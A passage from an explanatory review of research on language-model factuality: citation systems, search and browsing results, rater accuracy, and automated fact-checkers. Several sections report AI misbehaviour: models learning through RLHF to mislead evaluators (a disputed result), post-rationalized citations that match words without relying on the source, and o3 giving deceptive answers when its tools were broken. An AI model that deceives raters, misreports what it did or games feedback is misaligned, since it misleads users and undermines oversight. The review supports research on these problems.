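Menick and colleagues argue that the format favours such answers. Nobody publishes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model has nothing to quote in support of a denial. The slogan is easy to find, and it is close enough to support that a rater can justify marking the answer "supported". The format works well where someone has debunked a myth. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, for example, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article on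 the subject. The argument is slightly overstated for the Red Bull question, since a model could have answered "caffeine" and found a quote for that. But it applies fully to claims such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher", the team's own example of a truth that no short quotation can establish.

The rater-limit explanation depends more on what the raters knew. Their comments suggest they could see that such claims weren't true. Under the instructions, they also shouldn't have marked an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Yet the answers passed, so giving the raters more evidence would have changed nothing. In the earlier arithmetic, a falsehood that a rater notices but doesn't mark down contributes nothing to d. Clearer instructions might have fixed this. The team says its training data hadn't covered such edge cases and suggests deliberately collecting more of them.

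The comparison with Gopher can't show which feature was responsible, because GopherCite had search, quotes and training on ratings, and Gopher had none of them. Search may have brought up the slogan, and feedback may then have helped or hurt. To separate their effects, the team would have needed to run TruthfulQA on a version of Gopher that could search but had not been trained on ratings.

WebGPT did much better than GopherCite on the same test. Their base models, GPT-3 and Gopher, each gave answers that were both truthful and informative about 21% of the time. WebGPT reached 54% and GopherCite 22%, although both systems had search, exact quotes and raters who could read them. The two teams graded answers differently and started from different models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but differences in grading are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap. One likely reason for the gap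 is that WebGPT's raters had to judge how trustworthy each source was, whereas GopherCite's raters saw only a title and a quote. WebGPT could also search again when the first results were poor, and combine several quotes in one answer.

Menick and colleagues see quoting as one tool among several. They share the WebGPT team's worry about cherry-picked evidence and also propose debate as a remedy.

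### Evidence in conversation: LaMDA and Sparrow

Two chat systems from 2022 brought evidence into training in other ways. Google's LaMDA learned mainly from people who corrected its replies (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Crowdworkers talked with the model, picked out statements that needed checking and looked them up with a search tool. They then rewrote the reply to include what they had found, with web addresses where appropriate. The team trained LaMDA to imitate the whole process, using the same tool.

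In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because Miró's career was mostly over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. The model then searched for the two names, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it in the reply to the user with a statement that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to a gallery's website.

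Thoppilan and colleagues measured LaMDA's groundedness, the share of replies with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources can support. The model scored 73.2% on 784 conversation turns. Its "citation accuracy" of 65% is the share of replies needing a source that included a web address, whether or not the page backed the claim. The team notes that grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the source may be wrong.

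LaMDA provides little evidence about the rater-limit explanation, because the people who could check facts mostly wrote training examples rather than choosing between answers, and the model gained a search tool at the same time. Groundedness also rose noticeably after an earlier round of training that aimed only at quality and safety, so part of the final score did not come from checking sources.

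Sparrow, from DeepMind, is closer to ordinary RLHF. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, showed raters four replies at each turn of a conversation. The model had written two after a Google search, and these came with a passage of roughly 500 characters from a web page. The other two had no evidence. Raters picked the best reply and judged whether each one was plausible and, if it came with evidence, whether the evidence supported it.

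This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing raters evidence. The model had searched only for the replies that came with evidence, so the two sets of replies differed in content as well as in what the raters could see.

Raters found 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence plausible and supported, based on 220 replies. The figure was 61% for the base model without Sparrow's training, prompted to search every time. But Sparrow also used best-of-8 selection, and with the same selection the base model reached 71%. The remaining 7 points would come from the rest of Sparrow's training. All these systems could search, so Sparrow's results back GopherCite's finding that feedback makes replies better supported.

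Glaese and colleagues also re-evaluated GopherCite on its own ELI5 questions, following the original procedure, and got 59% ± 7.4, where Menick and colleagues had reported 66.9% ± 7.0. The intervals overlap, so the gap may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

The Sparrow team also ran a small study of whether the model's answers were true. Raters held 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the base model without search. Some of the researchers then fact-checked the replies against outside sources, ignoring any evidence the model had given. They judged 63% of Sparrow's factual replies to be simply true, compared with 44% of the base model's. This is the most encouraging result from the three 2022 systems because someone checked the claims independently of the quotes. But the comparison has the familiar flaw that only Sparrow had search.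 The graders also belonged to the team that built Sparrow, and the two models answered different questions because raters could ask whatever they liked.

### Citations in newer systems

Search and citations are now standard in commercial chat products, and many companies offer "deep research" agents, which read many pages and write long reports with links. How often the links support the text depends heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results from two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On one from 2025, with PhD-level research questions, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Anthropic's Claude with search. On DRACO, a newer benchmark built from questions people had asked the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality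 and 68% for factual accuracy. The DRACO scores come from detailed marking schemes with penalties, so they don't mean that a third of the citations were wrong.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked reports from 14 language models for working links, relevant pages and accurate facts. The models did well on the first two, but factual accuracy was the weakest score for every provider. It also fell when the models searched more deeply, while the other two scores held steady. A reader or hurried rater who only clicks a few links to see whether the pages look relevant would miss this decline.

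A model may not have based a claim on the document it cites, even if the document supports the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In what they call post-rationalization, a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever page mentions it.

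Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from documents with citations, relied on the documents it cited. They collected its cited answers to Natural Questions, then pasted a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information, so a model that relied on its sources should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but had not cited.

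Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates what the experiment shows. The 57% is how often the model cited a document after a phrase was planted in it, and ordinary documents don't contain planted phrases. The model may also have used one document for its answer and cited another by mistake. They tested a single model from 2024 and say that the evidence is limited. Still, the result shows that a model can attach citations by matching words. If a model produces its answer first and then looks for a source, training on citations can raise its reward by improving the search for sources without changing the answers.

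## How much of the improvement came from the model's own searching?

WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow all gave documents to both the model and the raters, so their results mix the effect of the model's own searching with the effect of better-informed feedback.

The effect of search is the easier of the two to measure, because a researcher can build the same model with and without search, or switch off the search tool in a finished model.

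### Retrieval without feedback

The WebGPT team inferred that its system hallucinated less than GPT-3 partly from a study called *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. In it, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) built chatbots at Facebook that retrieve documents before each reply. The paper opens with an example of GPT-3 wrongly describing Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, as a former Go champion.

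In the basic design, one network turns the conversation so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another network has already done the same for every passage in the collection. The software adds the passages whose vectors best match the conversation's to the conversation, and a model uses the result to write the reply. According to the review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the retrievers picked five documents from all of Wikipedia.

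The models learned to predict replies that people had written in two collections of conversations. Raters judged the models' own replies only after training, to evaluate the models, so their preferences played no part in it. The best models with retrieval gave over 60% fewer hallucinated replies than standard models without it. Retrieval also raised a measure of how knowledgeable the replies were, by 85% on topics outside the training data and by 70% on topics within it.

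So this part of the case that WebGPT hallucinated less was evidence about retrieval, and it would have applied equally well if WebGPT's raters had never seen a reference. But the 60% figure may not carry over to larger models, because Shuster and colleagues used models with between 220 and 770 million parameters, which can store far fewer facts than GPT-3.

### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, includes the same kind of comparison for much larger models. OpenAI ran each model with and without a browsing tool on three sets of prompts. Two sets, from LongFact, contain requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. The third, from FActScore, contains requests for biographies.

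The table shows the share of claims with factual errors, with browsing off and then on. The figures come from two charts in OpenAI's card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The models o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
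|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |

Browsing removed about three-quarters of the errors in biographies by o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but only 24% to 43% of the errors in their LongFact answers. It helped most where the models did worst from memory, which fits Shuster and colleagues' results. o4-mini's error rate on broad concepts rose slightly with browsing.

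The differences between models are just as large. GPT-5 Thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it, on all three sets. So did GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, although its lead on biographies was tiny (5.6% against 5.7%). Something other than search at answer time clearly matters a lot. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, but its description of the training is too general to show whether better-informed evaluators contributed.

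A model can also lower its error rate by saying less, and these two charts don't show how many correct claims each model made. A third chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, includes that number. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, and o3 averaged 7.7. Together, these figures imply roughly 0.3 wrong claims per answer for GPT-5 Thinking and 1.1 for o3. GPT-5 Thinking therefore made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per answer and 0.5 fewer correct ones, which is an improvement by most standards. Both models could browse, so access to search can't explain the gap, though GPT-5 Thinking may have used it better.

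### Can the grader be trusted?

For the LongFact and FActScore prompts, o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 then looked up the claims in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure, without a person checking them individually.

For the ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also used a grading model with web access. It had people independently assess some of the same claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is plausible, since people miss many errors even with unlimited time, but OpenAI was settling disputes about its own grader.

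An agreement rate of 75% between people and the grader is low for measuring rare errors. If the checked claims were typical, the two would disagree on about one claim in four, while the grader found errors in only about 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims. The 4.5% figure is therefore not precise. Comparisons between models are safer because the same grader judged both.

Comparisons between browsing and no browsing may also overstate the benefit of search, because the browsing model and the grader read the same web. If the model repeats a false statement from a prominent page, the grader may find that page and approve the claim. A model answering from memory benefits less from this kind of shared mistake. However, o3 had the highest error rates of the models in the browsing chart, so it didn't obviously benefit from being graded by copies of itself.

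### The newer system cards

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again uses a grader with web access. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and current events.

OpenAI's hallucination tests for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't compare browsing on with browsing off, so they can't separate the contribution of search from that of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company takes conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, then measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the results as ordinary error rates, because it chose the conversations for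 earlier models' failures.

The cards do show what happens when a model needs search and can't use it. In one test for the GPT-5 card, OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing but made the browsing tool unreliable. It classified 61% of o3's answers as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI had deliberately broken tools during GPT-5's training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. In a similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that its search tool was missing. An evaluator can reward a model for admitting that it couldn't search without checking any facts, because whoever disabled the tool already knows that the model couldn't have looked anything up.

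### A harder test

Search has made some older tests too easy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 Thinking answered 55% correctly without web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 95.1% correctly with search. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's items contain errors.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. A judging program extracts the claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. For programming,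 it instead counts answers that contain an invented package, import or function.

Fan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with and without web search. Both models now have successors, so the size of the difference with search is more informative than the absolute rates.

| Hallucination rate, search off → on | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
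| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search cut the average rate by 29% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and by half for Opus 4.5. With search, Opus 4.5 went from having the higher average rate of the two to having the lower, so the benefit depends on the model as well as the questions. Two of the eight rates rose with search, but only by two or three points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size.

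On HalluHard, turning on search reduced hallucination more than moving to a newer model did. Without search, GPT-5 Thinking's average hallucination rate was 64.8%, 11 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Turning on search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate by another 15.6 points. OpenAI's LongFact results suggest the opposite, since GPT-5 Thinking without browsing did better than o3 with browsing. This is probably because LongFact asks about well-documented subjects that a good model can answer from memory, while many HalluHard questions depend on details that are rare on the web.

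The rates without search are also high because HalluHard counts a true claim with a wrong citation as a hallucination, and a model answering from memory must recall the source as well as the fact. GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access in a separate test, described in a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations, and the claims themselves may have improved less than the rates suggest.

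The judging program agreed with two postgraduate annotators' consensus on 97.0% of decisions about citations and 87.9% of decisions about whether the source backed the claim. Both figures are higher than the 75% for OpenAI's grader, but the task was easier because the annotators only had to compare a claim with a source. The check covered only ten answers, with a little over 120 claims, all about research papers. Even so, the two annotators needed around ten hours, which few companies would give a rater in ordinary training.

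### Errors that remain with search

Fan and colleagues counted citation errors and content errors separately for research questions, and found that search had fixed far more of the citation errors.

| Research questions, search off → on | Wrong citation | Source doesn't back the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

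In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but the paper says the answers should not change over time. A rater who only checked that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

Fan and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the models' inability to open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models could cite a paper without having read the relevant part. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 Thinking more research papers, which may explain why Opus did better. Later in the conversation, models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong citations from their first answer.

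For legal questions with search, OpenAI reported an error rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, while Fan and colleagues reported 35.6% on HalluHard. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use and counted factual errors, while HalluHard uses questions chosen to be hard and also counts unsupported claims. But neither figure alone is a useful estimate of how often GPT-5.2 is wrong about the law when it can search.

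### What switching search off can't measure

To separate the model's searching from the raters' checking, a researcher would need four versions of a model.

| | No search when answering | Search when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by raters without evidence | A | B |
| Trained by raters with evidence | C | D |

Switching search off in a finished model compares A with B, or C with D, depending on how the developer trained it. The rater-limit explanation is about the difference between A and C, or between B and D. No on/off test can measure that difference, because the model has had the same training in both settings.

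An on/off test may also overstate the benefit of search. A model has to learn which pages to open and which to believe, and raters who can see its sources may teach it to do this better. If so, the gap between C and D would be wider than the gap between A and B, and some of the apparent benefit of search would come from feedback.

Still, search could plausibly account for all of WebGPT's gain. WebGPT's share of false answers on TruthfulQA was about 40% lower than GPT-3's, and retrieval cut hallucinated replies by more than that in Shuster and colleagues' experiment, with no raters involved in training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. A model's own searching can't explain a difference between A and C, because neither model can look anything up when it answers.

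## Do search and evidence make people better judges of facts?

None of the projects so far isolated the effect of giving raters evidence, but we can still check two conditions that must hold if the rater-limit explanation is right. Raters must miss many false claims without tools, and they must catch many more with search or evidence. Both conditions concern d, the probability that a rater catches a false claim.

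### How many errors do raters miss?

WebGPT's raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured a similar problem among crowd workers, who marked errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Language models wrote these texts, following hidden instructions to use an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style. The researchers then checked 300 of the outputs for factual errors themselves.

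The table shows the share of outputs, excluding refusals, that each group marked as having a factual error. If the workers flagged 4.3% of outputs and 20.3% actually had errors, the workers caught at most 21% of the faulty outputs, even if every flag was right. The last column gives this upper limit for each style.

| Style | Workers | Researchers | Highest possible d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
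| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

The workers flagged cautious outputs for factual errors three times as often as assertive ones, although the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious outputs. Complex language did not significantly change how often the workers flagged factual errors.

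These limits are rough. They treat the researchers' own labels as correct, and with about 60 outputs per style, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The workers' figures also combine about four people's verdicts on each output, which hides some errors that only one person noticed. If each of four workers independently caught 30% of the faulty outputs, their combined verdict would catch about 22%, though even a d of 0.3 is low.

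In the opening model, with b = 1 and c = 4, every guess has a positive expected reward when d is below 0.2. The workers' d was probably below 0.2 for assertive text and not far above it for ordinary text. A model could therefore earn more reward by sounding surer of the same claims. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

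### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

A model that learns from raters' approval might learn to make errors that raters are less likely to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people caught before and after reinforcement learning.

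| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, people's approval rate for the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one reading example, the trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

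In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this result. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general idea that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the drop in the table is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

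The "before" column should be more reliable, because the reported bugs are in the reinforcement learning, but it still overstates how well the readers did. Guessing between the two answers would catch half of the wrong ones, and the readers caught only 53% to 59%. The passage contained all the evidence they needed, but at about 5,000 tokens it would take most people well over ten minutes to read.

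Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correct labels, rather than on a stand-in for human judgement. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comes close to testing the rater-limit explanation, because the main change was a more accurate evaluator. However, the experiment compares flawed feedback with perfect feedback, which no search engine can provide, and it may depend on the same disputed code.

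### Search results, given or found

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested the effect of search more directly. They had three language models answer 54 TruthfulQA questions in three ways: correctly, with a minor hallucination and with a major one. They verified that the hallucinated answers were false. The 560 participants each rated nine answers for accuracy, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

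One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group ran its own searches, starting from a query the researchers had typed in. The last two columns give the change from the group without search, in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

| Average rating | No search | Fixed results | Own search | Effect of fixed results | Effect of own search |
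|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 | +0.02 | +0.26 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 | −0.38 | −0.37 |

Search helped people judge both kinds of hallucination, and it made little difference whether they searched for themselves. The gap between ratings of genuine answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 points without search to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches. But the effects are modest, since participants with search still rated minor hallucinations around 3.4, above the midpoint of the scale.

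People rated genuine answers higher only when they did their own searches. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the two groups' search results, and suggest that people may distrust evidence an AI presents to support its own answer.

The conditions favoured search because about 91% of the result sets contained at least one correct answer, a share that may be lower for obscure facts. The study's background section cites a less encouraging result from Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Searching can return more of the same misinformation, as it did with Dunn's false claim about precognition.

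### Evidence from an AI assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked workers to judge a chat model's sentences with and without an AI assistant. The workers could search the web even without the assistant, so the study measures what it adds to people's own research. Trained fact-checkers provided the reference labels, with three people voting on each sentence.

The assistant split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against them, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, used the majority verdict, and measured confidence by how much the runs agreed.

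The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had more to contribute. The researchers compared nine versions of the assistance with no assistance, using separate groups of workers. The table shows some of the results.

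| What workers saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Opposing arguments from two AI outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

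(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. A chart caption puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the breakdown by the AI's verdict fits 67.3%.)

Selected quotes were the only assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. With reasoning and verdicts added, the workers did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had repeatedly warned them that it could be mistaken. Showing the verdict and confidence score without reasoning also led to over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not lead to a statistically significant amount.

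Si, Goyal and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2023, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. According to Jain and colleagues, that study found that retrieved passages avoided over-reliance in general fact-checking. Hosking and colleagues cite its finding that people can rely too much on a model's convincing but wrong explanations. Explanations for both sides reduced this problem but also made people less willing to trust the model when it was right. The DeepMind workers likewise gained nothing from seeing opposing arguments.

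The evidence that selected quotes help is weaker than it looks in the table. The 6-point improvement has a p-value of 0.023, which is not very convincing when the researchers tested nine kinds of assistance. In a later round with more experienced workers, quotes did not help significantly. The full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The assistant was also more independent than the models in WebGPT and GopherCite. It looked for evidence for and against a sentence that another model had written, whereas the WebGPT and GopherCite models chose quotes for their own answers. Their raters may therefore have benefited less from the evidence.

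### Ability, effort and instructions

A rater who has a search engine but misses an error may have failed to find the right evidence, or may never have looked. Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet the workers flagged only a small share of the faulty outputs. They checked each pair of outputs for seven kinds of error and were paid £0.60 per pair. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, too little time for most people to fact-check two texts properly.

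Nahar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making participants who ran their own searches upload a screenshot of the results, so the measured benefit applies to people who did search. Raters who are allowed but not required to search would probably benefit less.

More motivation doesn't necessarily help with subtle errors. In the same study, people who said they enjoy demanding thinking rated major hallucinations lower than other people did, but did no better on minor ones. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance. On sentences the AI had misjudged, it rose from about 61% to 67%, which was barely statistically significant. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance.

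Experience seems to have mattered more. Between the first and last rounds, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The first group rated about 25 sentences an hour, while the average in the last round was 13, though that includes workers with assistance, which slows people down. The later workers may have become more skilled or just spent longer on each sentence, and the study can't separate the two. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to rounds, so better workers may have been more likely to return.

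Instructions affect what raters do with the errors they notice. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark errors and a separate group to score overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. When workers had to check for specific errors before scoring overall quality, their scores followed the errors more closely. The checklist may have increased the penalty c without giving the workers any new evidence.

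The weight on refusals matters too, because the opening model assumed that leaving a claim out earns 0. If raters instead deduct r for a missing answer, asserting pays whenever

d(1 − p) < (b + r)/(b + c).

With b = 1, c = 4 and r = 1, the right-hand side doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. A rater who catches 40% of falsehoods would then still reward every guess. (The refusals in Hosking and colleagues' experiment were mostly failures to do reasonable writing tasks, so raters may be more forgiving of an honest "I don't know" to a factual question.)

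### What this implies for d

Neither search experiment reports d, so converting their results into d takes some guesswork. For Nahar and colleagues' study, suppose that a rater catches a false answer whenever they rate it below some cut-off, and that ratings follow a bell curve. The effect of about 0.37 standard deviations for major hallucinations would then raise d from 0.20 to about 0.32, or from 0.50 to about 0.64. These estimates are probably a little high, because the published standard deviations seem to be for each participant's average over three answers, and single ratings vary more.

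Jain and colleagues don't give separate accuracy figures for true and false sentences. If d was close to overall accuracy and selected quotes helped equally with both kinds, d rose from about 0.67 to 0.73. If 40% of the sentences were false and the quotes helped only with those, the same overall improvement would mean that d rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

The table shows how these changes would affect which claims are worth asserting, assuming b = 1 and c = 4, as before, and no false alarms.

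| Assumed change in d | Asserting pays before | Asserting pays after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.32 (search, poor raters) | p > 0 | p > 0.37 |
| 0.50 → 0.64 (search, better raters) | p > 0.60 | p > 0.69 |
| 0.67 → 0.73 (quotes help with all sentences) | p > 0.70 | p > 0.73 |
| 0.67 → 0.82 (quotes help only with false ones) | p > 0.70 | p > 0.76 |

Search would change a model's incentives most if the raters started out poor. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that hurried crowd workers start near 0.2, at least on that kind of text. These workers are also the least likely to use a search engine properly, so the first row may be optimistic for them. Search helps better raters too, but the improvement would discourage only a narrow band of extra guesses.

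False alarms could matter as much as missed falsehoods. With b = 1 and c = 4, if a rater wrongly flags more than 20% of true claims, even a claim that is certain to be true scores worse on average than silence. The DeepMind workers' accuracy on difficult sentences, 67% to 73%, is low enough to allow a false-alarm rate above 20%. Evidence that confirms true claims may therefore be as valuable as evidence that exposes false ones.

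On this evidence, raters miss many errors, which supports the first part of the rater-limit explanation. Support for the second part is weaker, because search and quotes help people only moderately and under fairly good conditions. A developer who wants a much higher d would probably do better to combine several judgements. In Jain and colleagues' first round, a majority vote over about five workers was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix), compared with 75.1% for individuals. The best result, 91.3%, came from accepting the AI's verdict on most sentences and having workers with selected quotes decide the 280 uncertain ones, about 15% of the total, by majority vote.

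## How do automated fact-checkers score a long answer, and how often are they right?

Combining several people's judgements makes fact-checking more accurate, but even one judgement is slow and expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, note that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $4 each. Their experiment used 2,960 biographies for training, which they checked with a program. At those rates, checking them by hand would have taken about 444 hours and cost nearly $12,000.

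### From a biography to a score

The best-known programs all work in much the same way. Tian and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an error-filled biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. Shortened, it describes him as a flutist, born in Paris in 1951, who has performed at the Sydney Opera House.

1. **Extract.** A language model breaks the text into atomic claims, each with a single piece of information: Ma was born in 1951, he was born in Paris, he is a flutist, and he has performed at the Sydney Opera House.
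2. **Retrieve.** The program looks for evidence on each claim. It might cut Ma's Wikipedia article into short passages and pick the five that match the claim best.
3. **Judge.** A language model reads the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it. Paris passes. The year fails because Ma was born in 1955, and "flutist" fails because he plays the cello. If no passage mentions the Sydney Opera House, that claim fails too, even if he has played there.
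4. **Aggregate.** The passages support one claim out of four, so the biography's factual precision is 25%. A model's score is the average over many answers.

Checking whole sentences would be cruder, because many sentences are partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of sentences in biographies ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported claims.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

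Min and colleagues designed FActScore to check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article. The program extracts claims from one sentence at a time, so a claim may start with "His notable film credits". The unclear "His" does no harm, because the program checks every claim in a biography against the same article.

A claim that refers to someone only as "he" is hard to check with a search engine. SAFE, a checker that Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. It then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question and looks up the rest on Google.

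*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that both programs extract too much. Long answers contain advice, opinions and comparisons that no document could confirm, and a checker that treats them as facts will mark them unsupported. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe an event or state in the real world. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

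| | Written for | Claims it checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | biographies | everything in the text | the person's Wikipedia article |
| SAFE | many topics | those that pass a relevance check | Google searches |
| VeriScore | many topics | verifiable claims only | up to ten Google results per claim |

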